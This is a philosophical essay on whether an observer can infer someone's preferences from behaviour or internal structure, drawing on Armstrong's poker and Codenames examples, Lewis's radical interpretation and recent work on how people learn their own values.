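The clearest test is the case where Alice glimpses Bob's cards and sees that they are weak. Suppose the observer starts out 90% sure that she wants the money rather than Bob, and is 99% sure that she believes what she saw. If she calls, the observer can be 99.9% sure that she wants the money. If she folds, the observer can be 92% sure that she wants Bob. As with the commuter who heard the radio announcement, the observer can infer what she wants from what she does because he has good evidence of what she believes.

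But the 99% figure is an assumption about how Alice's mind processes what she sees. Armstrong's reply to the objection was that, without such assumptions, an Alice who wants love could act exactly like one who wants money. He considers such agents perfectly plausible, though not human by our model of what a human is. He doesn't construct one in the post, so the two below are illustrations.

### Two Alices who are not human

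Suppose Alice wins $150 by calling if her hand is better and loses $50 if it isn't. If the evidence gives her a probability q of having the better hand, her expected gain from calling is 150q − 50(1 − q) dollars. This is positive when q is above 25%, so she calls above that threshold if she wants to make money.

Inverted Alice draws the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. If it supports a probability q that she is ahead, she believes the probability is 1 − q. She also wants Bob to win. If they compare cards, his delight at having the better hand is worth 150 to her, and his disappointment at having the worse one is worth −50. Folding is worth 0 either way. She believes Bob is ahead with probability q, so she values calling at 150q − 50(1 − q), as the money-seeker does.

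| What she sees | Money-seeker | Inverted Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's cards are weak | Thinks she is ahead, calls to win | Thinks she is behind, calls to lose |
| Bob has the straight flush | Thinks she is behind, folds to save money | Thinks she is ahead, folds to avoid winning |

Whether the observer can detect inverted Alice depends on the sizes of her rewards. If she wanted to lose money, dollar for dollar, winning would be worth −150 to her and losing +50. She would then call only when q was above 75%, and the observer could identify her on any hand where the evidence put q between 25% and 75%. But a reward function can contain any numbers, including ones that make her behaviour indistinguishable from that of an Alice who wants to win.

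Inverted Alice always does what she believes will get her what she wants, unlike the reversed planner and reward pair, which aims for what it likes least. She has every arrow in the standard arrangement and violates only claim (b), that observations move beliefs towards the truth. An observer who knew only which parts of her receive which information would still get her preferences backwards, because he would not know what each part does with that information.

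Another Alice violates the claim that observations don't change preferences. She always believes she is ahead, even when she sees Bob's straight flush. Seeing weak cards in his hand makes her want the money, so she calls, while seeing strong cards makes her want to please him, so she folds. She takes the same actions as the money-seeker, but her policy comes from the left-hand column of the poker table and the money-seeker's comes from the top row.

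### Keeping up the inversion in conversation

Inverted Alice needs two inversions to play like the money-seeker, one in her beliefs about the cards and one in what she wants. She needs more to answer questions like the money-seeker. If someone asks who has the better hand, the money-seeker looks at Bob's weak cards and answers "I do". Inverted Alice believes Bob has the better hand, but she also has to answer "I do". If someone asks what she is hoping for, she has to say "to win", although she wants to lose.

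A single further inversion can produce both answers. Suppose she has swapped the meanings of "win" and "lose", and inverted similar phrases such as "the better hand". When she says "I want to win", she means that she wants to lose. Likewise, if the dealer announces that she has won, she understands him to mean that she has lost, which she must believe to react as the money-seeker does.

That makes three inversions. When the dealer pushes the chips towards her, she must also take this as a sign that she lost. The next month, the money-seeker has done well enough to rent a bigger flat. Inverted Alice believes she is poorer, so to rent the same flat she must also want to live beyond her means. Any part of her life that depends on who won will need another false belief and another odd desire to cancel it.

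No observation exposes her, because each correction is there to prevent that. But the corrections make her much stranger than the table of calls and folds suggested, because she is always wrong and never suffers for it.

### A different mind or different names?

Inverted Alice may therefore be just the money-seeker under another description. Both women have an inner state that occurs when Bob's cards are weak and makes them call. We describe this state as the money-seeker's belief that she is ahead and as inverted Alice's belief that she is behind, but if it has the same causes and effects in both women, they may differ only in how we label them.

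Armstrong considers a similar problem in the sequel, *Figuring out what Alice wants part II*. Alice and Bob are now teammates in Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to help the other pick out a card. The words left on the table are "Dolphin", "New York", "Comet" and "Lice". Bob says "Aquatic", meaning the dolphin. Alice has a mental map of how Bob associates words, and on it "New York" is the closest word to "Aquatic", perhaps because it is on the coast. She revises the map after each round, and each revision makes it worse.

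She could be trying to win with a terrible map of Bob's mind, but Armstrong thinks that, on these facts alone, the map is better called a negative of Bob's. He would call it a bad map of Bob's mind only if it had the right connections to the rest of her, for example as part of a larger model of Bob that she used whenever she saw or thought about him.

Inverted Alice, as described so far, doesn't meet this standard. Nothing connects her inner state with being behind except the name we gave it. The name would be easier to defend if, for example, the same state also occurred when she vividly remembered hands she had lost. Without a fact like that, the relabelling objection looks right.

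### Charity in interpretation

Philosophers have a more general reason for siding with the money-seeker. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, and asks how these facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means. He stresses that he is asking what makes an answer correct, not how anyone would find it out, and he proposes six principles that a correct answer must more or less satisfy.

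One of Lewis's principles is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Inverted Alice satisfies this just as well as the money-seeker does. Another, the principle of charity, is that Karl should believe what he ought to believe and desire what he ought to desire. Lewis quotes the philosopher Donald Davidson, who sought a theory on which a person is "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good" by the interpreter's own standards.

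In its crude form, charity favours whichever interpretation makes more of a person's beliefs true. Suppose Alice sees Bob's cards in a hundred hands. She is right about who is ahead every time if we interpret her as a money-seeker, and wrong every time if we interpret her as inverted Alice. On this view, the second interpretation is bad because it makes her so consistently wrong about what is in front of her.

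The crude form would misjudge the commuter, though, because it counts against saying that she has a false belief about the tunnel. Lewis therefore suggests a version that allows for errors we would have made ourselves with the same evidence and training. There should be some common way of learning from experience that would lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly his. The commuter passes this test because nobody told her that the tunnel had reopened. Inverted Alice fails it because no way of learning that we share would lead someone who sees weak cards to believe they are strong.

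The case against inverted Alice depends almost entirely on her beliefs, because the principle of charity counts much less against her wants. Most people can understand wanting to lose a card game to please someone they are attracted to. By contrast, Lewis's own example of an unintelligible desire is a "bedrock craving for a saucer of mud", which Elliott quotes in *Radical Misinterpretation*, an exposition and defence of Lewis's theory.

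How damaging this is depends on whether charity is just a rule of thumb, in which case inverted Alice might be an exception. Lewis holds that it is more than that, because our common-sense theory of persons partly defines the words "belief" and "desire", so nothing counts as a person's system of beliefs and desires unless it more or less conforms to that theory. Elliott emphasises that the theory expects people only to be more rational than not, which leaves plenty of room for ordinary mistakes. Inverted Alice's mistakes are not ordinary ones, so on Lewis's view her inner state is not a belief that she is behind.

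### An inversion that no evidence touches

Lewis thought that, without charity, a person's behaviour and evidence could not settle which interpretation of the person is correct. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis (1983) argued that "perverse" interpretations can fit a person's inner states just as well as sensible ones, because one mistake compensates for another.

He first requires an interpretation to fit the causes of a person's mental states as well as the behaviour those states produce. If a certain state is typically caused by round things in front of someone's eyes, it is a good candidate for the experience of seeing something round. This requirement already counts against inverted Alice, who believes Bob's cards are strong because she sees weak ones.

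But Lewis's argument uses possibilities that a person can never tell apart. To adapt it to poker, suppose Alice sends all her winnings to a distant relief fund, and nothing she ever sees or does will depend on whether the fund feeds people or poisons them. On the natural reading, she is 90% sure that it feeds them. Feeding them is worth 1 to her and poisoning them −1, so the fund's expected value to her is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

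She would play for the money just as hard if the two possibilities were swapped in both her beliefs and her values. She would then be 90% sure that the fund poisons people, and she would value poisoning them at 1 and feeding them at −1, so the fund would still be worth 0.8 to her. Any evidence she receives is equally likely under both possibilities, so it would leave the 0.8 unchanged.

This Alice reads Bob's cards correctly, so a glimpse of them won't reveal her strange beliefs. Asking her about the fund won't either, because Lewis counts speech as behaviour and the swap leaves all behaviour the same. She is a better counterexample than inverted Alice because her strange beliefs are all ones she never has occasion to test, whereas inverted Alice had to get visible facts wrong.

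Lewis concludes that fit alone leaves a person's thoughts radically indeterminate. Charity, or "humanity", rules out the poisoner. In his version, this means favouring attitudes that we would find reasonable in someone who had lived that person's life. He holds that a thought has its content partly because the best interpretation of the person assigns it that content, and that the best interpretation is chosen partly for its reasonableness, so he denies that charity is a discovery or a bold guess about human psychology.

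Lewis uses an example from Saul Kripke to illustrate how the reasonableness of content can decide between interpretations that fit the same behaviour. "Quadding" is like adding for small numbers, but gives 5 whenever one of the numbers is above a certain limit. A pupil who has only ever added small numbers has behaved exactly like someone who quadds. Lewis says that she is adding by default, and that to count as quadding she would have to do or say something that fits badly with adding.

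Similarly, an Alice who wants to lose could show it by folding after seeing Bob's weak cards, which would be hard to reconcile with wanting money. The human Alice who loves Bob would fold in that situation, but the non-human versions never do, so the default reading still holds.

### A real but exceptional mind

Lewis allowed for something close to inverted Alice. In his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he withdrew the idea that we should interpret Karl in isolation, and held instead that the meaning of one of Karl's states depends on the role that state normally plays in creatures of his kind.

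Lewis's analogy is a mass-produced pocket calculator. In this model, a certain hardware state means that the number 6099241494 is stored in register 17, because of what that state normally does. One calculator has a manufacturing defect that makes the state do something else. If we had only that calculator, we would have no reason to read the state as that number. He says that the defective calculator nevertheless has the number in register 17, because that is what the state means in calculators of its type.

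A woman could be defective in the same way. Suppose that in people generally, a certain brain state occurs when they have evidence that they are losing, and makes them act accordingly. In one woman, a crossed connection causes that state when she has evidence that she is winning, and another crossed connection cancels the effect on her behaviour. By Lewis's revised standard, she may believe that she is losing even though she acts as if she is winning.

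As Elliott explains, we have to interpret Karl's kind before we can interpret Karl. On this theory, a few members of the kind can have states that rarely or never have their normal causes and effects. There can't be many, since the normal role is whatever the state does in most members. So there could be one inverted Alice among humans but not a whole population of them, because if everyone had the crossed connections, the state would be the belief that one is winning.

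### The case against charity

Some philosophers reject the idea that good interpretation determines what a person thinks. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, assume that there is a fact about what an agent called Karla believes and wants, and that an interpretation is correct only if it matches that fact. They point out that what counts as a charitable interpretation depends on the interpreter, so three interpreters with different beliefs, desires and evidence would each read Karla charitably and still attribute different beliefs and desires to her.

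They also argue that an interpreter cannot use existing theories of rational choice to fully infer Karla's beliefs from her choices, for much the same reason that Nora's bets look like Tom's. Descriptive theories don't solve this problem either. An interpreter can use prospect theory, a well-known account of how people actually choose, to infer "decision weights" from people's choices, but the theory does not specify which beliefs lie behind those weights. So even with a realistic model of human error, the interpreter could not work out what Karla believes.

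Elliott calls it a myth that Lewis relied on such derivations. Lewis's theory draws on the causes and effects of inner states as well as on choices. If Elliott is right, this part of the argument does not apply to Lewis. The eye-of-the-beholder complaint seems harder to answer, although all three interpreters would presumably agree that Alice can see Bob's cards.

McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, gives another argument against charity. If Davidson were right that interpretation has to be charitable, anyone with beliefs would have mostly true ones, so nobody could seriously wonder whether the external world exists or whether other people have minds. McGinn finds this absurd. The argument seems strong against the crude form of charity and weaker against Lewis's improved form, which allows for massive error in someone who has lived under massive deception. That exception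 doesn't cover Inverted Alice, because nobody has deceived her.

### What follows for the observer

If inverted Alice is a possible mind, the observer can be wrong about her, and watching her will never correct his mistake. Suppose he thinks that ordinary money-seekers outnumber inverted Alices by 10,000 to 1. Either kind of person is equally likely to do everything she does, so after a lifetime of observation the odds are still 10,000 to 1. He may be right to ignore the possibility that she is inverted, but his only reason is what he already believed about people.

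If she is the money-seeker under another name, there is no hidden fact for him to get wrong. Armstrong's claim that behaviour is not enough still holds, because the behaviour fitted both sets of labels and choosing between them required the principle of charity. But the choice no longer looks like a gamble. Lewis even said that if anyone proved that all the known principles allowed two perfect but different interpretations, this would show only that we had not yet found all the principles.

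According to Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, Davidson, by contrast, suggested that such ties were as harmless as the choice between Fahrenheit and Centigrade. That comparison doesn't fit Alice's case. Both scales lead to the same choice of coat, but a friend who wanted to help Alice would hand her the pot if she were the money-seeker and hand it to Bob if she were inverted Alice.

Armstrong's position is closer to Lewis's than his talk of plausible agents suggests. In the discussion under *Figuring out what Alice wants*, a commenter worried about attributing one set of values to someone who actually had another. Armstrong asked what "actually" having them meant. The commenter roughly defined a person's actual values as those he, the commenter, would conclude the person had if he had enough information and a long time to reflect. This definition doesn't distinguish our two women, because if an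 observer only has information about what Alice says and does, that information will fit both of them however long he reflects. Armstrong thought that the assumptions people use to interpret one another are part of the definition of human values, so without those assumptions there are no values for an observer to learn.

Charity also fails to settle some ordinary cases. Suppose Alice folds whenever Bob looks confident. She may take his confidence as a sign of strong cards and fold to save her money. Or, as *Figuring out what Alice wants part II* suggests, she may think he is a good bluffer, expect his cards to be poor, and fold to lose. Both beliefs about Bob and both motives are reasonable, so neither interpretation makes her stranger than the other.

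An observer could still tell whether Alice wants to win money or lose it if Alice learns from experience. Suppose Bob looks confident in ten hands running and turns out to have strong cards in all of them. An Alice who wants money will keep folding, while one who wants to lose will realise that he isn't bluffing and start to call. But if the Alice who wants to lose never revises her opinion of Bob, or revises it in the wrong direction like the Codenames player, she will also keep folding, and the observer will conclude that she wants the money.

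## What looking inside the agent adds

If Alice never revises her opinion of Bob, an observer can never tell from her play that she wants to lose. If he could look inside her head, he might find the parts that hold her beliefs and preferences and read their contents. But he would see only parts and connections, and would still have to work out which parts held her beliefs and which held her preferences.

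### Three levels of knowledge

Suppose Alice is a robot running a computer program. The observer could know three things about her:

- Black-box knowledge covers her inputs and outputs. He can put her in any situation and see what she does, which gives him her policy.
- White-box knowledge covers her algorithm. He can run the program one step at a time and see that one module passes a number to another, but someone has replaced every name in the program with a random string.
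- Structured white-box knowledge includes the right names, so he also knows which module holds beliefs and which holds preferences.

Full access at one level gives full knowledge of that level, but moving up a level takes an extra assumption.

Black-box knowledge doesn't determine the algorithm, because many programs produce the same policy. One program might add 7 to a number and then subtract 7, while another leaves the number alone. Engineers often face this problem when they reconstruct a machine's workings from its inputs and outputs, and they usually pick whichever model suits the job. They may also choose a family of models in advance and use the data to select one, which they call a grey-box approach. Preferring short programs works well here too, since it gets rid of pointless steps like adding and subtracting 7.

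White-box knowledge doesn't determine the names. The observer already has the whole program, so running it again won't help him.

Armstrong, who proposed these three levels, thinks people have an odd mix of information about one another. We see each other's behaviour, and our theory of mind supplies some labelled structure, such as the assumption that someone who freezes on stage is probably afraid, but we see almost nothing of the algorithm, the level between the two.

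### Swapping the labels

Suppose the commuter's program for choosing a route has three modules:

- X outputs 1 if the radio has announced that the tunnel is open, and 0 otherwise.
- Y outputs 1 every evening.
- Z multiplies the two numbers. It picks the tunnel if the result is above 0.5 and the bridge if it isn't.

The natural interpretation is that X is her belief that the tunnel is open, Y is how much she values saving ten minutes, and Z is the action selector. But the observer can swap the labels on X and Y. With the labels swapped, she is always certain that the tunnel is open and places no value on saving time until the radio mentions the tunnel. The program is the same, but taking the bridge no longer counts as a mistake, because she had no reason to take the tunnel.

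Armstrong's graph includes an arrow from observations to preferences, which the standard arrangement lacks. Without it, X couldn't be the preference module, because X receives the news, and the swap would fail. He includes the arrow because people are not ideal agents, and he doesn't want the method to fail just because one stray neuron carries observations into someone's preferences, or because two modules share some memory. With the arrow, beliefs and preferences both receive observations and both feed the action selector, so any program that fits the graph still fits it after the swap. Armstrong adds that if only the graph matters, the labels are arbitrary, and a module could just as well be called "tuna".

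### Modules that only pass things on

The observer also has to decide where each module begins and ends. He could draw the boundary of the action selector around X, Y and Z together. The graph still requires a belief module and a preference module, but each can just pass the radio signal to the action selector unchanged. All the arrows are then in the right places, although "beliefs" and "preferences" do nothing else. This is almost the same as the indifferent planner. He could also expand "preferences" to include nearly the whole program, which gives the greedy explanation.

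A preference for simplicity makes this worse. It helps the observer choose between programs, but it misleads him when he chooses between labels, because the conduit version has a shorter description than the natural one. The description is shorter because the observer doesn't have to specify where the real boundaries between the modules are.

One of Armstrong's readers objected that dividing a program into modules usually makes it shorter. For example, when hockey teams switch ends for the second period, a description that keeps each team's aims separate from its skills needs only one change. Armstrong replied that the division that shortens a program most probably doesn't separate preferences from everything else, but he allowed that it might and thought the question worth testing.

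Smolin and Wilder (2026) faced a similar problem in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They asked whether a single number, interpreted as a language model's degree of belief, could predict its answers to 16 different prompts about the same case. In one set of cases, a patient might have chronic kidney disease, and the prompts asked for probabilities, decisions about testing, and bets. They point out that one number can encode any behaviour if the rule that turns it into answers is flexible enough. The number would then be a belief in name only, because the rule alone would explain the answers.

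They therefore required the chance of choosing an action to change steadily in one direction as the belief grows. For a yes-or-no decision, their rule is

log-odds of acting = α + b × log-odds of the belief

where α and b are constants for each prompt. With this restriction, a belief inferred from some of a model's answers still predicted the others well. For the most capable models, it explained 60–90% of the variation in them, and adding a second hidden number didn't detectably improve the predictions. Weaker models did much worse.

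This is good evidence that "belief" is a useful label for something in capable models. It is weaker evidence about preferences, because many of the prompts stated how bad each kind of error would be or the payoffs of a bet, so the experimenters had supplied much of the preference the model was supposed to have.

### Assumptions that fix the labels

To prevent swaps and conduits, the observer has to define beliefs and preferences more fully. The table shows how some structural assumptions of the kind Armstrong proposes apply to the commuter.

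| Assumption | What it rules out | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and preferences receive observations and feed the action selector | Labelling Z as "beliefs" | The swap and the conduits |
| Preferences change more slowly than beliefs | The swap, and a "preference" that just carries the radio signal | A "preference" that never changes and has no effect |
| Taking the bridge without the news was a mistake | Any labelling on which she never makes mistakes | Labellings that disagree about her other drives |
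| Sudden changes in preferences come with personal crises | Her values changing the moment the radio mentions the tunnel | Slow changes in her values |
| A red face and shouting show anger | Labellings on which she is delighted while shouting at a traffic jam | Many readings of what she does calmly |

Armstrong suggests making the slow-change assumption precise by measuring how much information from observations reaches each module. Suppose the radio reports every evening whether the tunnel is open, and it is open half the time. X then carries one bit of information about the report each evening, and Y carries none. A conduit also carries one bit, so the observer can rule it out as a preference.

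But a constant that the action selector ignores would pass this test perfectly, so the observer must also require that different preferences would sometimes lead to different actions. In people, preferences only tend to change slowly, and some beliefs are just as stable. Someone can lose their taste for oysters after one bad meal, yet believe for fifty years that Paris is in France.

In machine-learning terms, these assumptions have to come from supervised learning, in which a person provides the right answers for some of the examples.

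### Alice's algorithm

Armstrong wrote out Alice's poker decision as a short program with two heuristics, each of which produces a score. The odds score is her chance of winning if Bob's hand is random. The manner score depends on how Bob is behaving. The program combines them using a weight a between 0 and 1:

P = a × odds score + (1 − a) × manner score

She calls if P is above 0.5 and folds otherwise. A second version of the program has the comparison sign reversed, so she calls if P is below 0.5.

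With her four tens, the odds score is 989/990, or about 0.999. Suppose Bob is so confident that the manner score is only 0.1.

| Rule | a = 1 (only the odds count) | a = 0 (only Bob's manner counts) |
|---|---|---|
| Call if P > 0.5 | P = 0.999, calls | P = 0.1, folds |
| Call if P < 0.5 | P = 0.999, folds | P = 0.1, calls |

These are the four combinations of motive and belief that her play couldn't separate. She folds under two of the programs. With the ">" sign and a = 0, she expects to lose and folds to save money, while with the "<" sign and a = 1, she expects to win and folds to let Bob have the pot. An observer who can read the program can tell these cases apart by the sign and the weight. He also learns how far she trusts the odds. He couldn't learn that from a single call, because with the ">" sign she calls on this hand for any a above about 0.44.

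But this interpretation depends on what the scores mean. The odds score is hard to misinterpret, because it rises whenever her hand gets better relative to a random one. Without the names, all we know about the manner score is that it falls when Bob looks confident.

In the program with the ">" sign and a = 0, the manner score could be Alice's estimated chance of winning. A score of 0.1 then means that she expects to lose, and she folds to save money. But if she takes Bob for a bluffer, the score may be her estimated chance of *losing*. Then 0.1 means that she expects to win, and she folds to avoid beating him, because under the rule she calls only when she will probably lose. An observer who reads the whole program still can't tell whether she folds to save money or to avoid beating Bob.

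Two further facts would justify treating the manner score as a belief about her chance of winning. The first is that the score changes in the right direction with experience. Suppose the score for a confident Bob falls from 0.4 to 0.1 after several hands in which he looked confident and had strong cards. An estimate of her chance of winning should fall after such hands, while an estimate of her chance of losing should rise. The second is that the program also feeds her own cards into the score, and the score rises when they are better, as her chance of winning would.

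The weight a is another clue. If a is 0.5, the program averages the two scores, and averaging a chance of winning with a chance of losing would make no sense. This is evidence only if we again apply the principle of charity and assume that Alice's program makes sense.

Watching Alice play might never reveal any of this. With four tens and a = 0.9, P is at least 0.899 whatever the manner score is, so an Alice with the ">" sign will always call. The observer has to look inside her to see that the manner score is changing, and in which direction.

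Armstrong argues that people can sometimes work out what an algorithm's symbols mean, because only a few interpretations make sense when the internal structure is rich enough and the agent relates well to the real world. For example, if a neuron fires in response to photographs of dogs, including ones very unlike those in its training data, it has at least a superficial connection to dogs. He suggests that brain scans could provide some of the same evidence about people by showing how the brain handles particular concepts.

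### When the learning goes the wrong way

The Codenames player fails the learning test. Her program uses what the programmer called Bob's word map to look up how far each word on the table is from Bob's clue, and picks the closest. Suppose the clue is "Aquatic", and the map has "New York" at a distance of 0.3 and "Dolphin" at 0.6. She picks "New York", and Bob reveals that he meant "Dolphin". A good learner would reduce the distance between "Aquatic" and "Dolphin", but she increases it to 0.7.

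If she goes on like this, her map may end up with every distance d on Bob's map replaced by 1 − d. The word with the smallest 1 − d has the largest d, so she would then make exactly the same choices as a saboteur who understands Bob perfectly and always picks the word furthest from his clue. Her program is too short for us to tell from it whether she misunderstands him or is failing on purpose.

Armstrong would still call it a map of Bob's mind, though a bad one, if it had the right connections to the rest of hers. So learning in the right direction is good evidence that something is a belief, but not a requirement. Armstrong doesn't say how many good connections outweigh bad learning, and it's hard to see how anyone could give a general answer.

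### Preferences that no module contains

Alice's poker program has a variable for her chance of winning but none for her love of money, which appears only in the ">" sign.

In response to Armstrong's three levels, a commenter raised the general problem that an agent's algorithm might have parameters a, b, c and d, while its preferences might be some function f of them that only onlookers calculate. No part of the algorithm would then deserve the label "preferences", however much the observer knew about it.

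Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way we interpret the robot and each other. He said the programmer could label the variables, but another labelling might be clearer or more useful for our purposes. He thought preferences might turn out to be a natural concept once someone had worked on defining them. Another participant replied that every model is in some observer's head, including the decision about where a black box begins and ends, so this problem is not specific to preferences.

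I think the objection survives these replies in a weaker form. -->

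## How people learn about their own values

Even if the observer found a part of the commuter's brain that could rightly be called her "preferences", it might hold only her best guess at what she wants. A law student who realizes in her third year that she never wanted to be a lawyer thinks she has been acting on a mistaken belief about what she wants, not that her wants have changed.

Her case casts doubt on four claims of the standard arrangement. If she is right about herself, claim (f) fails, because she didn't know her own values. If she did want to be a lawyer until the second year, claim (c) fails instead, because her preferences changed while she was studying. She may also have wanted the career so badly that she overrated how well it would suit her, contrary to (d). It isn't obvious that a thought like "law is a good job" splits into a belief and a preference, as (a) requires.

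### Felt reward as evidence

AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell have proposed that people hold beliefs about their own values and revise them much as they revise any other belief. They distinguish this from learning in the looser sense of adapting. A rat that gets food for pressing a lever will press it more often, but it doesn't have to represent its own values to do so. A person who says "I thought I wanted this", by contrast, is describing a belief about their values that turned out to be false.

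Wentworth and Lorell use "values" to mean a structure inside the mind. What a person says, what she chooses and how much pleasure she feels are all useful signs of her values, but each can mislead. Facts about the outside world don't settle what she should care about, so she needs other evidence to learn what her values are. Wentworth and Lorell propose that the brain's reward signals, such as enjoyment and disgust, are that evidence.

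Their example is a diner trying escamoles, a dish eaten in Mexico City. She revises her opinion four times:

1. She enjoys the taste, and concludes that escamoles are good.
2. Someone tells her that they are ant larvae. She pictures herself eating squirming larvae, feels disgust, and lowers her estimate.
3. Someone else tells her that they are very healthy. She already counts health as valuable, so she raises her estimate as far as she trusts the speaker. She doesn't need a new feeling for this.
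4. She thinks it over. She knows that she recoils automatically from putting insects in her mouth, so her disgust is weaker evidence about her values than it seemed. She partly reverses the second revision, though she may still feel some disgust.

The standard arrangement can handle the third revision, because escamoles have become a means to health. The others need arrows that it lacks:

- values and automatic reactions → reward signals
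- reward signals → beliefs about values
- beliefs about values → action selector

Her values may stay the same throughout the meal, so (c) can hold while (f) fails. But they now affect her actions only through her estimate of them. When she is unsure, she acts on an average of the values she thinks she might have.

People naturally talk about their values in this way, which Wentworth and Lorell consider strong evidence for their account. This evidence seems weaker than they suggest. Someone who used to like sailing but no longer does might well say "I thought I liked sailing" because it makes a tidier story. The fourth revision is a better place to look for evidence because it makes a prediction.

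### Explaining away a feeling of disgust

When an effect has two possible causes, learning that one of them was present makes the other less likely. Statisticians call this explaining away. If the lawn is wet and you find that the sprinkler was on, you have less reason to think it rained.

The following numbers are an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose the diner's disgust has two independent possible causes. Eating escamoles may really go against her values, to which she gives a probability of 0.30 before she feels anything, or she may have a built-in aversion to insects, to which she gives 0.20. Either is enough to produce disgust, and nothing else produces it. Then

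P(disgust) = 1 − 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.44

P(against her values | disgust) = 0.30 / 0.44 ≈ 0.68

Now she learns that she does have the aversion. It would have disgusted her whatever her values were, so the disgust is no longer evidence about them:

P(against her values | disgust and aversion) = (0.30 × 0.20) / 0.20 = 0.30

Her estimate returns to its starting value. If she is only 90% sure of the aversion, her estimate is 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.37, because without the aversion her disgust could only have come from her values. This is closer to the partial reversal in the example.

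An animal that learned only by reinforcement would presumably avoid the dish after feeling disgust, whatever caused the feeling. The account is therefore falsifiable, which counts in its favour, but Wentworth and Lorell support it with everyday examples rather than an experiment.

It is also unclear how the diner decides which feelings to discount. In *Valence & Normativity*, Steven Byrnes describes a smoker who wants to quit. Byrnes uses "valence" for a signal by which the brain marks each thought as attractive or unattractive. The smoker finds the thought of a cigarette attractive and the thought of himself as someone with an urge to smoke unattractive. On this account, the urge and his dislike of it are both matters of valence, and which one prevails depends partly on what he is paying attention to.

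If Byrnes is right, the diner who dismisses her disgust as a reflex may just like the idea of being someone who isn't squeamish, rather than having discovered which of her feelings reflect her values. Byrnes adds that what people say they value depends heavily on this kind of self-image, because speaking makes them think about how they will come across. So when an observer asks people about their values, they will emphasize honesty and family more than their behaviour would suggest.

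### Whether there is anything to discover

Byrnes doubts that people's desires move closer to any fact about their values, as the word "learning" would normally imply. He contrasts moral reflection with mathematics, where someone who accepts certain axioms is committed to whatever follows from them, however she gets there. A person who reflects on her values can come to like a new way of reflecting, such as trusting her gut, and this changes how she judges everything afterwards. She might have reached different values if she had considered the same questions in a different order, or she might go round in circles.

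Wentworth and Lorell reply that a person's values are real to the extent that one consistent set of values compactly describes her reward signals. They compare values to a fictional character such as Harry Potter. A reader can be wrong about him because the books portray him consistently enough for claims about him to be true or false.

This account distinguishes a change in values from a change in beliefs about values. Suppose a man thought he would do almost anything for power, then finds that he can't bring himself to mistreat a colleague to get it. If he would have been just as reluctant ten years ago, he has learned something about his values. If his reward signals have changed, as a person's may with age or pregnancy, it makes more sense to say that his values have changed.

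Sometimes both descriptions fit. Rats normally dislike intensely salty tastes, but seek them out when their bodies lack salt. They may have switched from disvaluing salt to valuing it, or they may have valued a healthy balance all along. Wentworth and Lorell would choose whichever description compresses the rewards better. That choice determines whether (c) is true of the rat, and so whether an observer can combine evidence from before and after the rat became short of salt.

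Compression is a form of Occam's razor, which failed to identify preferences from behaviour. Here it has more information to use, because the data are rewards, which are already marked as good or bad, rather than actions. But Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that human reward signals might not compress well into a single set of values. In that case, people's beliefs about their values would not refer to anything, and the law student could be neither right nor wrong about what she had always wanted.

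### Facts and values in a single number

Jessica Taylor raises a different objection in *The Obliqueness Thesis*. She argues that human brains don't divide neatly into a part for beliefs, which changes with learning, and a part for values, which doesn't. She suggests that even the parts that look most like values may work like the Q-values used in reinforcement learning.

A Q-value estimates the total reward that will follow from taking an action in a given situation. After each attempt, the learner moves the estimate a small way towards the reward it got. Suppose an ice-cream stall is open on half of days and an ice cream is worth 10 to a child. If she moves her estimate a tenth of the way each time, it will hover around 5. From 5, it would rise to 5.5 after a good day or fall to 4.5 after a bad one. She would also settle on 5 if the stall were always open but the ice cream were worth only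 5 to her.

An observer who found this number in her head could not tell how much she likes ice cream, because the number combines how good the ice cream is with how often she gets it. Claim (a) fails for that part of her, even though the number works as it should. The observer might still find the two quantities stored separately elsewhere. A record of her rewards would distinguish the two cases, because the reward at each visit is 10 or 0 in one and always 5 in the other.

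Taylor also points to the effect of language and argument. Reflecting on morality can change both what people say they value and how they act. People can also switch between saying that they help others for their own benefit and saying that they look after themselves in order to help others, while behaving much the same. These arguments are informal, as Taylor says of the whole debate. They make it doubtful that anyone has a set of values that reflection leaves untouched, but they don't rule out a division accurate enough to predict everyday choices, such as what someone will order for lunch.

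### Values in the possibilities a person represents

*Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (Aronowitz, 2024) argues that even if an observer found a clean record of someone's rewards, it would not contain all her values. A person has to divide the world into options before she can weigh them, and Aronowitz thinks that some of her values lie in how she does this. In reinforcement learning, this division is called the state space.

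Aronowitz's main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. She no longer thinks it matters whether she mixes meat and dairy. But when she plans lunch, she still asks herself "meat or dairy?", where someone else might ask "spicy or mild?", and the question affects what she eats. Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent, having given up her old values in one sense but not in another.

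The natural reply is that Masha's question is just a trace of values she used to have. Aronowitz calls this view "mere reflection" and accepts it for some machines. If engineers build one robot to trim hedges and another to find its way through a hedge maze, the trimmer needs a map that shows the height of the hedges, while the navigator needs only a floor plan. Anyone could guess each robot's job from its map, but the maps add nothing to the robots' goals, because the engineers derived the maps from those goals.

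People don't derive their divisions from their current goals. In one experiment Aronowitz describes, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. The French speakers were more likely to press it when a moving person changed direction, which matches how French uses verbs of motion. Memory is also slow to change, and rebuilding every distinction each time one's values shifted would take much effort. So a person's divisions can preserve information about what matters to her that her current rewards don't contain. Aronowitz argues that this makes them part of her valuing, though only for agents with limited powers of thought. She acknowledges that she found no study testing whether past values persist in this way, so the example of Masha remains only a plausible story.

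Her other example shows why this matters for inference. Hamza always picks the option he thinks is best for birds. When buying windows, he divides them into single- and double-glazed, and chooses double glazing because it is slightly safer for birds. He also knows that visibly coated glass is much safer than transparent glass, but he doesn't think to sort the windows by coating.

To put invented numbers on it, suppose a window kills this many birds a year:

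| | Single-glazed | Double-glazed |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent | 10 | 9 |
| Coated | 3 | 2 |

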